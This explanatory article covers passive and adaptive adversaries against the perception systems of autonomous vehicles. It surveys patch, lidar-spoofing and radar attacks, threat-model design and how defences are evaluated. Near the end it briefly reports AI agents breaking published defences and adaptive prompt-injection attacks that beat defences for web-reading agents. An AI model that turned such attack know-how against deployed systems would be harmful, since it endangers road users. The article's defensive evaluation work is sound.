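# Passive and active adversaries in the security of safety-critical perception

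## What "passive" and "active" mean for an attacker of perception

The perception system of a self-driving car, drone, aircraft or robot uses raw sensor data to work out what objects are around it, where they are and how they are moving. The machine steers and brakes based on this information, so anyone who can falsify it can influence the machine without touching its software. People who design defences start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Much of the published work assumes a passive attacker, who prepares an attack without regard to the defence and never adjusts it. An active attacker studies the defence, or watches how the vehicle reacts, and changes the attack in response. Security researchers also use "passive" in two other senses, so a claim such as "the system resists passive attacks" can be true in one sense and false in another.

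### From the sensor to the brakes

A car follows a van along a clear road. Its camera captures a frame, which is a grid of pixels, and a neural network called the detector turns the frame into a list. Each entry contains a rectangle in the image, a label such as "van" and a confidence score. At about the same time, the car's lidar scanner fires infrared laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with three coordinates each. A second detector searches the cloud for clusters that look like objects and puts a three-dimensional box around each one.

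Fusion then combines the data from the two sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles, describes two main ways to do this. Early fusion projects the lidar points onto the camera image, and one network learns from both. Late fusion keeps the detectors separate, projects each lidar box into the image, and accepts a match when the box and the camera's rectangle overlap by more than a set threshold. A tracker then links the van in this frame to the van in the last one to estimate its speed and direction. A prediction module extends the track into the near future, the planner chooses a path that stays clear of it, and the controller turns the path into steering and braking. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so if a van that does not exist gets onto the list early enough, the planner has no independent way to detect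 the error.

A false measurement does not always get that far. In *SoK*, another "systematization of knowledge" survey, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) graphed how errors spread through the vehicle in attacks from 121 papers. In one case, an attacker creates a ghost vehicle in the lidar's point cloud to make the car brake. On the short route, the detector reports a car directly ahead and the planner brakes hard. This requires a ghost at very close range, but faking objects within five metres remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors.

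The longer route looks more practical. The attacker keeps a moving ghost at medium distance over many frames, the tracker gives it a track, and the prediction module extends the track into the car's path. The planner then brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Because the tracker bridges missed detections, even a ghost that flickers can become a steady object. On either route, the false lidar object has to outweigh camera data showing an empty road during sensor fusion. These graphs record expert judgement, not measured success rates, though two specialists drew each one independently before agreeing on a common version.

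Other machines arrange the steps differently. Drones depend heavily on motion sensors to stay level, and many also use a downward-facing camera to measure drift over the ground. Projected light can disturb that measurement. Some newer cars replace most of the chain with a single learned model. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes end-to-end systems in which a network takes in camera images, navigation targets and the car's speed, and outputs a series of waypoints for the controller to follow. An outsider cannot inspect a list of objects in such a system, but the camera image still comes first, so a false image can still corrupt the waypoints.

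Some false measurements happen by accident. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, points out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perception failure. But only an attacker can look at the defence and try something else.

### Patches, objects and injected signals

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a vision model err. For example, a person still recognizes a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but the detector classifies it as a yield sign. The camera records the stickers accurately, and the mistake arises in the network.

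The attacker finds the pattern by optimisation, searching for a modified input X′ such that M(X′) ≠ y*, where M is the model, y* is the correct answer, and X′ differs from the ordinary input X only in the area of the patch. A print on a real road has to work from many distances and angles, so attackers usually optimise over a range of simulated views at once, a technique called "expectation over transformation". This only partly solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that precise and continuous effects are hard to get when the victim and the target are moving and far apart, because the view keeps changing while the patch is "generated offline and static".

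Patches are one kind of placed-object attack, in which an attacker leaves a print, material or object in the scene that emits nothing. These attacks work on radar as well as on cameras. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) fixed small metal-faced objects to a vehicle. The tilt of a metal surface determines how much of the radar's signal returns to the receiver, and the right combination of tilts changed the echoes enough that the radar's detection network missed the vehicle. Two such objects, disguised as car signs, had an attack success rate (the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated goal) of 93 per cent.

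In signal injection, the attacker sends light, sound or radio energy into the sensor to falsify its measurements. The simplest case is the lidar ghost. A lidar computes distance from the delay between a pulse and its return, so an attacker who sends pulses with the right timing can make points appear where there is nothing. Similar methods can hide a real object by masking its returns. These attacks are limited by the narrow range of angles they can cover, the number of false points they can create, and the timing checks in newer lidars. In the studies that Khan and colleagues collected, attacks on cameras mostly rely on physical objects, while attacks on lidar and radar rely more on interference with the sensor and tend to assume full (white-box) knowledge of the perception model.

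### Three meanings of "passive"

The distinction between passive and active attackers is much older than self-driving cars. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, contrasted a passive eavesdropper, who taps a line and tries to decipher the messages, with an active saboteur, who may also impersonate a user or alter and replay messages. Their first example is a system that is safe against the eavesdropper but gives no protection against the saboteur.

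User A encrypts a secret so that only B can read it, and sends it with A's name on the outside. B confirms receipt by sending the secret back, encrypted for whoever is named as the sender. An eavesdropper who sees both encrypted messages can't learn the secret. But a saboteur, Z, can intercept the first message, replace A's name with Z's, and pass it on. B then follows the protocol and returns the secret encrypted for Z, who can read it. Dolev and Yao show that the protocol becomes secure if A puts the sender's name inside the encryption, but that adding another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol makes it breakable again.

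The cryptographic meaning of "passive" is not much use for perception. Someone who only watches a car falsifies nothing, whereas every patch and laser attack falsifies something and so counts as active. The term is still used for a preparatory stage. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026), the attacker begins with "passive observation", a long recording of normal traffic on the vehicle's internal network. The attacker then rewrites one channel, the car's measured sideways offset, on its way from the sensor to the steering controller.

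In sensor security, a passive attack emits no signal. *TileMask* describes its attack as "passive-reflection-based" in its subtitle to distinguish it from earlier radar attacks that transmit their own signals and may need to synchronise with the victim's radar to within a nanosecond. *MetaWave* (2023) likewise presents a "passive mmWave attack" (millimetre waves are the radio band that car radars use), in which specially designed material tags make objects vanish or appear. Checks that identify a foreign transmitter by its radio fingerprint can stop an attacker who transmits, but they don't work against tags, which have no transmitter. The term "passive" doesn't indicate whether the attacker chose tags to evade those checks or had never heard of them.

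Engineers also classify sensors as active or passive, which adds to the confusion. A lidar or radar is active because it sends out energy, and a camera is passive because it only receives it. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore discusses blinding a camera with a laser under the heading "Passive Sensor Attacks", even though the attack works by emitting light. In "active defence", the word has another meaning, usually that the defence does something to test a measurement, such as varying the pulses a sensor sends out.

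Researchers who evaluate defences care instead about whether the attacker takes the defence into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined detectors meant to flag manipulated images and distinguished three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks only the model, unaware that a detector is in place. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and how its designers trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters and can try to fool the model and the detector at once.

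Later papers used other names for the unaware attacker. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) speaks of "oblivious attacks", and *AuxBlocks* (2019) of a "static adversary". The 2018 paper argues that tests against such an attacker are worth little, because any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence. It says the oblivious attacker entered the literature only as an extremely weak case, to show that some defences fail even there. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) agrees that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard". The assumption persists despite this criticism. *AD²* (2026), a detector of signal injection against end-to-end driving systems, states that its evaluation covers only attackers who do not know about the detector.

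The term "white-box" can mislead here, because an attacker can know everything about the model without knowing anything about the defence. The static adversary of *AuxBlocks* is in this position. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives its attacker the complete parameters of the vision model but no access to the other sensor inputs, the controller or the driving rules. This attacker therefore has no chance to prepare for a driving rule that happens to catch the attack.

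From here on, "passive" has the meaning it has in the evaluation of defences, extended to cover the attacker's behaviour at run time. A passive adversary chooses an attack without regard to the defence and does not change it while the system runs. An active adversary chooses or changes the attack in response to the defence or the system's behaviour. The extension is needed because an attacker can watch a car respond. Unlike an image classifier that labels a single picture, a car processes frame after frame and moves in public, where an attacker can see it slow down or drift and adjust the attack.

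### What the attacker uses, and whether the attacker responds

An attacker's means are separate from the attacker's responsiveness, and all four combinations occur in the literature. Examples of a placed object that does not change include the metal-faced objects of Zhu and colleagues and the vehicle camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026). In the latter, the attacker covers a vehicle with a static printed pattern that distorts the three-dimensional box the victim's detector draws around the vehicle, and the error carries through to the tracking, prediction and planning modules.

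Sun and colleagues describe the responsive counterpart, an attacker who drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, watches the victim through a rear-facing camera, and switches between precomputed patches whenever the victim does not turn as intended. A screen emits light, so it fits the definition of a placed object imperfectly, but it belongs in that category because it acts as a picture in the scene and does not override the sensor.

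The attackers in the *AD²* evaluation inject signals that disturb the camera images, without any knowledge of the detector. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) describes a stronger "synchronized adversary", who aligns with the victim's radar beforehand and uses constant feedback to adjust the attack. *MadRadar* starts without knowing the radar's settings, estimates them in real time, and uses the estimates to add, remove or move objects in the radar's output. According to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), it makes these estimates only by observing the radar's signal from outside.

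| | Fixed attack (passive adversary) | Responsive attack (active adversary) |
|---|---|---|
| **Placed object** | The static printed camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* | The screen of Sun and colleagues, which changes with the victim's driving |
| **Signal injection** | The disturbances in the *AD²* evaluation, prepared without knowledge of the detector | The real-time radar attack in *MadRadar* |

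A printed patch can therefore come from an active adversary. Suppose an attacker learns that a car has a patch detector, computes a new pattern that fools both the vision model and the detector, prints it, puts it up and leaves. The print never changes and emits nothing, but this is still an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence "has been completely specified". It belongs in the right-hand column, and a defence tested only with patches computed against the undefended model has not been tested against it.

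A passive adversary can also use a laser. Someone who records a convincing ghost vehicle once and plays it at every passing car needs expensive equipment and careful timing, but does not react to what any particular car does. The ghost may move, as it does in the braking case of Zhang and colleagues, but the attack need not be responsive, because the ghost can follow a path the attacker fixed beforehand. Movement counts as a response only when something about the defence or the victim determines it. Zhang and colleagues mention SLAP, a projector attack that switches its image on and off in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors. The attacker is active even if the bursts follow a timetable set weeks earlier, because the detectors are the reason for the bursts.

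## Writing the threat model: what each assumption excludes

Nobody can properly test a security claim that doesn't specify an attacker. Suppose a manufacturer says that its car "resists patch attacks". A critic could refute this with one patch that covers half the road, and the manufacturer could dismiss any other successful attack by replying that no real attacker would go to such trouble. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the same problem in research, where a defence proposed without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The paper treats the threat model as part of the defence. For a perception system, seven questions cover what the attacker knows and can do. Each "no" excludes a group of attackers, against whom the claim offers no assurance.

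### Seven questions about the attacker

The most direct question is whether the attacker knows the defence. A threat model that assumes the attacker does not know it excludes everyone who would prepare an attack against the detector or filter as well as the model. An attacker may also know only part of the defence. The limited-knowledge adversary of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* knows the detection scheme but does not have the trained detector, so a claim that covers only this adversary may fail once a copy of the detector leaks.

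The answer should also name the component the attacker knows. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the whole system, because an attacker can have all the code for one component and none for another. The label "grey-box" is especially unreliable. For Khan and colleagues, a grey-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Sun and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has both, or at least has a model that behaves similarly.

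Assuming that the attacker knows less makes an attack paper's result stronger but a defence paper's result weaker. The attack in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* is stronger because it needs no knowledge of the victim's tracking, prediction or planning modules. A defence tested only against an attacker without that knowledge might fail against one who had it. A threat model borrowed from an attack paper may therefore be too weak for evaluating a defence.

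The next assumption is what the attacker can see. Sun and colleagues list the victim's model weights, real-time outputs and planned route separately. Their attacker never has the outputs or the route, but can still see whether the victim turns. Assuming the attacker can't access the outputs excludes attackers who read confidence scores or alarms, but not those who judge each attempt by how the car moves.

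A threat model should specify how many attempts the attacker gets, because an attacker with only one cannot learn by trial and error. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) measured how the number of queries affects an attack on an image classifier. The attack, HopSkipJump, submits altered images and learns only from the labels that come back. It seeks the smallest alteration that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label, and an alteration of size 3 or less counted as a success. The average size was 3.42 after 1,000 queries, 1.43 after 2,000 and 0.41 after 5,000. An attacker will not get thousands of queries against a car on the road, but may be able to practise elsewhere. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies vehicles that share sensor data by radio. These vehicles typically all use the same perception model, so the paper's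 attacker can study it by inspecting the copy in a vehicle they already control.

The threat model should separately state whether the attacker can change the attack during the run. If not, it excludes online attacks such as Sun and colleagues' switching screen, but still allows changes scheduled beforehand. If the attacker can make changes during the run, the model should state how quickly. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the attacker must fabricate and send false data within a single sensing cycle, without seeing what the other vehicles sensed in that cycle. Such limits come from timing and communication delays, so they hold even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

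Whether a defence works can depend on how many sensors the attacker can reach. If the attacker can reach only one, a defence can compare it with the others. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, tested PID-Piper, an earlier method that uses a learned model to compute safe control commands during an attack. They counted a mission as successful if the simulated drone or rover finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. PID-Piper succeeded in 100 per cent of missions with one type of sensor under attack, 20 per cent with two, and none with three or more. An evaluation that limited the attacker to one type of sensor would have missed these failures.

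A security claim that assumes the attacker cannot emit signals does not cover phantom lidar objects, false GPS signals or sound aimed at motion sensors. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* excludes all signal injection. The remaining attackers place physical objects, and they can still be active adversaries.

Inside access covers several different attackers. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes the attacker has already broken into the vehicle's software and can alter data as it passes between the sensors, the perception model and the controls. The attacker in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* has not broken into any of the victim's systems, and sends false data as a member of the group sharing data. Assuming that attackers have no inside access excludes both, so a manufacturer whose cars accept data from other vehicles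 cannot justify that assumption by pointing to the security of its own software. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers a sensible way to separate such cases by distinguishing physical, remote and privileged access, and judging each attack by the access it needs instead of giving every attacker all three.

### The gap between a passive and an active test

These answers define a set S of permitted attacks. For any attack a in S, let U(a) be the harm it does to the undefended model and D(a) the harm it does to the defended system. Both use the same scenes and the same measure, such as the attack success rate.

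A passive evaluation finds a₀, the attack in S with the highest U(a), and then tries it on the defended system. It reports

P = D(a₀).

An active evaluation looks for the attack that does the most harm to the defended system itself. It reports

W = the maximum of D(a) over all a in S.

W can never be smaller than P, because a₀ is itself a member of S and the maximum already takes it into account. The gap is

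G = W − P,

which is the amount of harm that the passive test misses. An attack here can be a rule as well as a pattern. "Show the first patch, and switch to the second if the car does not turn" is one member of S. A passive tester who considers only fixed patterns still chooses a₀ from S, so the inequality holds in that case too.

The active test may well give a lower figure than the passive test if the two allow different sets of attacks, for example if the passive tester may alter every pixel of an image and the active tester may use only printed patches. A real search may also miss the worst attack, so the measured figure is usually a lower bound on W. If the search finds nothing more harmful than a₀, the tester should report the result for a₀, which the threat model also permits.

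The gap measures only how far the passive figure understates the harm, so a small gap does not mean that a defence is good. A defence that does nothing has a gap of zero, because the defended and undefended models are identical and the best attack on one is also the best attack on the other.

Here is a constructed example with invented numbers. A buyer is choosing between two defences for the same camera system.

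| | Fixed attacks that get through (P) | Best responses that get through (W) | Gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence A** | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| **Defence B** | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

A does better in the passive test, and B does better in the active test. This could happen if A blurs any part of the image that has an unusually dense texture. Patches computed against the undefended model tend to have such textures, so A stops 90 per cent of them. An attacker who knows this computes a smoother patch, which A mostly doesn't blur. B makes the model itself somewhat harder to fool, which helps less than A does against the standard patch but still helps when the patch changes.

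The better choice depends on the share s of attacks that are best responses. If the rest are fixed, A lets through 10 + 70s per cent of attacks and B lets through 25 + 15s per cent. A is better when s is below 3/11, or about 27 per cent, and B is better above it. But the buyer cannot treat s as a constant, since attackers who learn that A is in use have a strong reason to change their patches.

### "Adapted" and "adaptive"

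Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish two ways to look for a best response. They call an attack "adapted" if its designer knows how the defence works, equips the attack to get around it, and chooses its configuration by experiment. Most researchers call this an "adaptive" attack. A "self-adaptive" attack also adjusts its own settings according to how the target and its defences respond. The paper then shortens "self-adaptive" to "adaptive", so the word does not have its usual meaning there.

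Adapting an attack means adding the right settings to it, and self-adaptation means tuning those settings well while the attack is under way. HopSkipJump has three settings: the radius within which it samples images, the number of samples and the size of each step. Some defences look for suspiciously similar queries, and an attacker can add settings for rotating or shifting each image to disguise the resemblance. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a sound evaluation needs both adaptation and self-adaptation, because an attack with the right settings but poorly chosen values will make the defence look stronger than it is.

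Their experiments show how much the attack's settings can matter. The defence stores queries that it has flagged as part of an attack. If a new query is too similar to the most recent of these, the defence returns the classifier's second choice instead of its first. Standard HopSkipJump succeeded in all 100 test cases without this defence and in 7 per cent with it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to control the attack's three settings, and success against the unchanged defence rose to 85 per cent.

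The standard attack succeeded every time against the undefended classifier, so no permitted attack could have a higher success rate there, and it qualifies as a₀. The gap for this defence is therefore at least 78 points. The success rate of a second attack, BAGS, rose even more against the defence, from 0 to 93 per cent, but much of that increase may have come from fixing a badly configured attack. Standard BAGS succeeded only 5 per cent of the time with no defence, and tuning raised that to 100 per cent.

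The attacker in these experiments did not know whether a defence was present, but learned what worked from the answers to its queries over many practice rounds. An attacker assumed to be ignorant of the defence can therefore still get past it if the threat model also allows enough attempts and some view of the result. The percentages apply to small images and a classifier that answers up to 5,000 queries per attempt, so they do not predict how much such an attacker would weaken a car's defence.

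### Three published threat models

Published threat models often leave some of the seven questions open. *Autonomous Vehicle: Security by Design* (Chattopadhyay and Lam, 2018) sets out a security framework for a whole car. *AD²* presents the signal injection detector mentioned earlier, and Dash and colleagues present DeLorean, a system that helps drones and rovers recover from false sensor readings.

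| Question | Chattopadhyay and Lam | *AD²* | Dash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the defence? | Unspecified | No | Yes, in one set of tests |
| Sees the output? | Can intercept messages inside the car | Cannot query the model | Unspecified |
| Gets repeated attempts? | Unspecified | No trial queries, but may practise on a substitute model | Unspecified |
| Changes the attack during the run? | Unspecified | Runs it continuously or at set intervals | Varies the false readings, with no stated reaction to the vehicle |
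| Reaches several sensors? | Not by spoofing | Cameras only | Yes, up to all of them |
| Emits signals into sensors? | No | Yes, in two of three attacks | Yes |
| Has inside access? | Yes, to the car's networks | Unspecified, though one attack edits digital images | No |

Chattopadhyay and Lam assume an attacker on the network who can intercept and tamper with all communication within and between vehicles and can add malicious devices. They divide the system into three layers. The innermost is everything inside the car's physical enclosure, including the sensors, the next is the gateway that connects the car to the outside world, and the outermost is other vehicles and infrastructure. They reason that spoofing the sensors would require physical intrusion, such as damaging a rear-view camera, so spoofing is not "a relevant or applicable threat".

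This reasoning applies to the sensor's housing and wiring, but a sensor has to let in light or radio waves, and an attacker can send false signals the same way without touching the car. Dash and colleagues extrapolated from published experiments and put the maximum range of such attacks at 200 metres, for GPS. Chattopadhyay and Lam also place adversarial attacks on neural networks outside their scope, which excludes patches as well. Their framework can support claims about messages and software updates, but not about perception.

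The paper is not consistent on this point. It lists the integrity of the sensor systems among its security objectives, which may only mean that nobody should alter the data inside the car. But it also calls for a way to detect GPS spoofing, which comes from outside. The exclusion matters for one of the paper's proposals, an obstacle sensor that overrides all other controls and stops the car when it detects an imminent collision. An attacker who can make that sensor report a false obstacle can force an emergency stop.

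*AD²* is more explicit about its limits. Its detector compares images from three cameras across two successive frames and classifies them as normal or as one of three kinds of attack, all simulated. The first uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, the second uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured strips, and the third adds ghost objects to the digital image. The reported accuracy was 100 per cent on 4,450 test samples, but the detector had trained on the same three kinds of attack, recorded on a different route. Two anomaly detectors not trained on the attacks did no better than chance on the ghost objects. The perfect score may therefore depend heavily on training with the same kinds of attack.

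The paper tests only attackers who do not know about the detector, on the grounds that an informed attacker would need very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic energy to evade it, and these are hard to produce amid background noise. This is a plausible obstacle to a finely computed pattern, but it does not apply to the ghost-object attack, which changes pixels directly. The difficulty there is gaining access to the image data, and the threat model does not specify how the attacker does so. An informed attacker might also try a response that does not need precision, such as a weaker blur that still disturbs the driving but looks more like ordinary camera shake. In the formal terms above, the paper reports P and leaves W unknown, and it names adaptive attacks as further work.

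Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can place signal emitters anywhere, manipulate any number of sensors, and keep each false reading small enough to go unnoticed for a time. They exclude attacks on software and communications, which they say existing techniques can handle, and they assume that the vehicle starts in a place free of attack.

DeLorean needs that clean start because it relies on its own record of the vehicle's estimated position and motion, kept in successive windows of time. When a separate detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current window, works out which sensors are under attack, and uses the previous window to estimate what those sensors should be reporting. If that earlier record is false, recovery begins from a false position. The assumption therefore excludes an attacker who waits at the launch site, where a delivery drone's position may be easiest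 to predict. None of the seven questions covers when an attack may begin, so a threat model needs to state that separately.

A slow attack can also corrupt the record later. The researchers found that a small, constant error in the GPS reading could go undetected for about 15 to 18 seconds, and made each window long enough to cover that time. They then simulated three attacks on a drone by an adversary who knows this design, one with random errors, one with gradually increasing errors and one with intermittent errors. DeLorean caught the random errors within one window. The other two attacks went undetected long enough to corrupt the stored record, and moved the drone 3.28 and 2.1 metres off its path. DeLorean recovered the drone both times because the errors were small.

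The gradual attack began 10 seconds into the flight and triggered the alarm at 25 seconds, with a window of 15.5 seconds. If the first window started at take-off, its last 5.5 seconds contained false data, and DeLorean kept it as clean. An attack shorter than a window can therefore still contaminate the record if it starts late in one window and triggers the alarm in the next. These tests include an active adversary, but they cover only three hand-chosen patterns on one simulated vehicle, with software adding the false readings. DeLorean survived all three, but a search for the most harmful pattern could still produce a higher figure.

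## Why passive models are chosen, and when the reasons hold

Most of the early defences for self-driving cars were published without a test against an attacker who knew about them. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers from the first five years of research on attacks against the AI components of these cars. Eight proposed defences, and only three of those reported any kind of adaptive attack. Researchers leave such tests out mostly for practical reasons. Some of these reasons are good, but they justify less than people tend to claim.

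### How often anyone checks

The three adaptive tests that Shen and colleagues found were of unequal strength. One team ran existing attacks against its own detector and found it hard to evade. Another attacked the camera and the lidar at the same time, to see whether a defence that compares the two would still detect the attack. The third looked for a weakness in its defence's reliance on the way solid objects block a lidar's view of whatever is behind them. All three defences survived. There are no such results for the other five. Practical obstacles to deployment got more attention, and seven of the eight papers had considered at least one, such as processing time or the need for new hardware.

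Attack papers in the same survey assumed that the attacker knew much more, and two-thirds of the attacks assumed complete knowledge of the driving system. So researchers were used to considering a well-informed adversary, but mostly when they were designing attacks.

Few of these studies looked at how the whole car behaved. Only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences in the survey (25.4 per cent) were tested at system level, with the perception output driving a real or simulated vehicle. For attacks on camera object detection, the most heavily studied target, the share was 7.4 per cent. Tests on recorded images can't include an attacker who watches the car and adjusts, because there is no car to watch. Testing only the detector can also give misleading results for fixed attacks. When Shen and colleagues ran stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the detector results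 often contradicted the whole-vehicle results.

These counts are old, and the survey expected practice to improve, but it is hard to say how much it has. The 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues sorts 48 attack studies along seven dimensions, none of which is whether the study included an adaptive test. It does record the defences they proposed. About 75 per cent proposed none, or only a narrow countermeasure to the attack they demonstrated. Sixteen recommended combining several sensors, often without evidence that this would stop the demonstrated attack, let alone one designed to fool the combination. The two groups must overlap, since they add up to more than 48. An attack study need not include a finished defence, but a manufacturer who follows its recommendation to add another sensor is adopting a defence that may never have been tested against any attack, passive or active.

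### "Adaptive attacks are too hard to carry out"

The claim that physics will prevent attacks has a poor record in this field. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper that concluded there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Within a year, two other papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera-based detectors.

Still, an attacker who projects infrared light at a car's camera faces real physical limits, and Khan and colleagues list several. Automotive cameras have filters that block most light beyond a wavelength of about 700 nanometres, so a beam that human drivers can't see needs far more power to register. Humidity, dust and sunlight weaken and blur the pattern over distance. But too much power saturates the sensor, which may make the detector less confident in the false object. *AD²* relies on this kind of difficulty when it leaves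 informed attackers out of its tests.

The argument is much weaker for patches. A pattern that must fool both the vision model and its patch detector may take longer to compute and may work from fewer angles, but printing it and putting it up takes the same work as for an ordinary patch. A defence designer who assumes that attackers can place a printed patch has therefore already assumed that they can overcome most of the physical difficulty of an adaptive one.

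When an attacker injects signals, adapting may require finer control of the beam or radio pulse than the attacker's equipment allows. The tester can then exclude signals that no transmitter can produce and still search all the others, including crude responses.

The tester can start with an adaptive attack in software, before building anything in hardware. Such an attack faces fewer restrictions than a physical one, so it tests the defence against something harder than it will meet on the road. If the defence survives a thorough search for such attacks, that justifies some confidence in it. If it fails, testing whether the attack also works physically becomes worth the expense.

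### Time, expertise and the price of an attack

A passive test needs only a stored set of attacks and can be run in an afternoon. An adaptive test has traditionally needed someone who understands the defence well enough to see how it might fail, and few people do. The problem is worse in driving because the work crosses several fields. Khan and colleagues point out that a group able to spoof a lidar may know little about computing patches, and vice versa. Common driving simulators also don't model how a laser interacts with weather or a sensor's circuitry, and a real test requires a closed track, a safety driver and an expensive instrumented car.

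The digital part of the work, though, has been getting easier for years. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how this happened with image classifiers. Researchers found that simple algorithms using little compute could break most defences far more reliably than a human adjusting images by hand. The human's job became writing code suited to the defence and running it, so most of the effort in a strong attack went into understanding the defence and writing that code.

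Language models can now do part of that too. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of published defences for image classifiers and asked them to produce images that would beat each one. A search of more than 600,000 papers yielded only 51 working implementations of real defences, since most of the published code would no longer run. The benchmark also includes 24 tidy versions written as teaching exercises. An agent could change each pixel of 1,000 images by a limited amount, and succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

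The agents followed the same stages a human expert would. They first had to get the defended classifier running, then rewrite it so that they could calculate how a small change to the image would change the output. Many defences contain steps that block this calculation, which makes them look stronger than they are. The agents then had to run a one-step attack to check that the calculation pointed in a useful direction, and finally an attack with many steps.

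In the preprint of March 2025, the best single agent broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or about 21 per cent. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. When the paper appeared that July, Carlini and colleagues reported 30 per cent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and 37 per cent for a combination of agents.

For a manufacturer, where the agents failed matters more than their overall success rate. The best agent in the preprint got 31 of the 51 defences running in the form it needed, made 22 of those suitable for the calculation, and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A company testing its own defence has working code and the engineers who wrote it, so it starts past the stage where many attempts failed. But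 the defences that reached the later stages may have been the easier ones, so 11 out of 22 isn't a reliable estimate of the rate a company would see.

These figures come from models of early and mid-2025 and cover only digital changes to small pictures. They don't directly measure attacks involving prints, lasers or moving vehicles. Attack tools have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

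Cost is still a fair reason not to run hundreds of adaptive attacks on a test track, but it is now a weak reason never to run one against the software, particularly when the defence is meant to protect a large number of cars.

### Fixed attacks make results comparable

If every team invents its own attack, a reader can't tell whether one defence did better because it was stronger or because it faced a weaker attack. A shared collection of stored attacks removes that doubt and lets others repeat the test.

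Such comparisons do produce useful information for anyone considering a defence, even without an adaptive attacker. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests several defences against a common list of attacks on two tasks, finding stop signs and estimating the distance to the car ahead. The second task uses the model from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that people use in real cars. One defence randomly resizes the image, pads it or adds noise to it before the model processes it. Under one of the attacks, this cut the average distance error from 18.34 metres to 4.62 when the car ahead was less than 20 metres away. At 60 to 80 metres, it changed an error of 4.65 metres into one of nearly 22 metres in the opposite direction.

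The same study also shows why a standard list of attacks is a poor substitute for the worst case. The study's attacks included the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step, and Auto-PGD, which takes many steps and adjusts their size. Researchers generally consider Auto-PGD much stronger. It caused a larger average error in distance estimation at close range, 34.45 metres compared with 18.34 for the single-step attack. But the single-step attack did more damage to stop-sign detection, reducing average precision to 72.65 per cent, compared with 95.09 per cent under Auto-PGD. A many-step attack should be able to do at least as much damage as a single-step one, so the most likely explanation is that Auto-PGD's settings did not suit this task. A buyer who saw only the Auto-PGD result would think the stop-sign detector was almost immune to attack.

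A stored collection of attacks also becomes less useful over time, because defence designers learn what is in it. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured this for AI agents that read web pages and documents, where an attacker can hide instructions in the text. Five defences kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to zero, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more often against four of the five. Designers of perception defences are also tempted to design against known attacks. Khan and colleagues found that one way of spoofing lidar appeared in eight of their 48 studies, and they suspect that a narrow range of attacks has shaped current defences.

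Comparability is therefore a good reason to run the fixed attacks, but not a reason to run only those. A team can publish both its score on the shared collection, so that others can compare it, and the result of the best attack it could devise against its own system.

### Safety engineering grew up around faults

Engineers who build cars and aircraft have long experience with parts that break. They can estimate how often a worn bearing or a corroded connector will fail, and add a backup. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million encounters.

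A passive attack fits this way of thinking because, like a fault, it comes from outside and does not adapt to the backup. A team with a good method for handling faults would understandably add "adversarial patch" to its list and keep using the same method.

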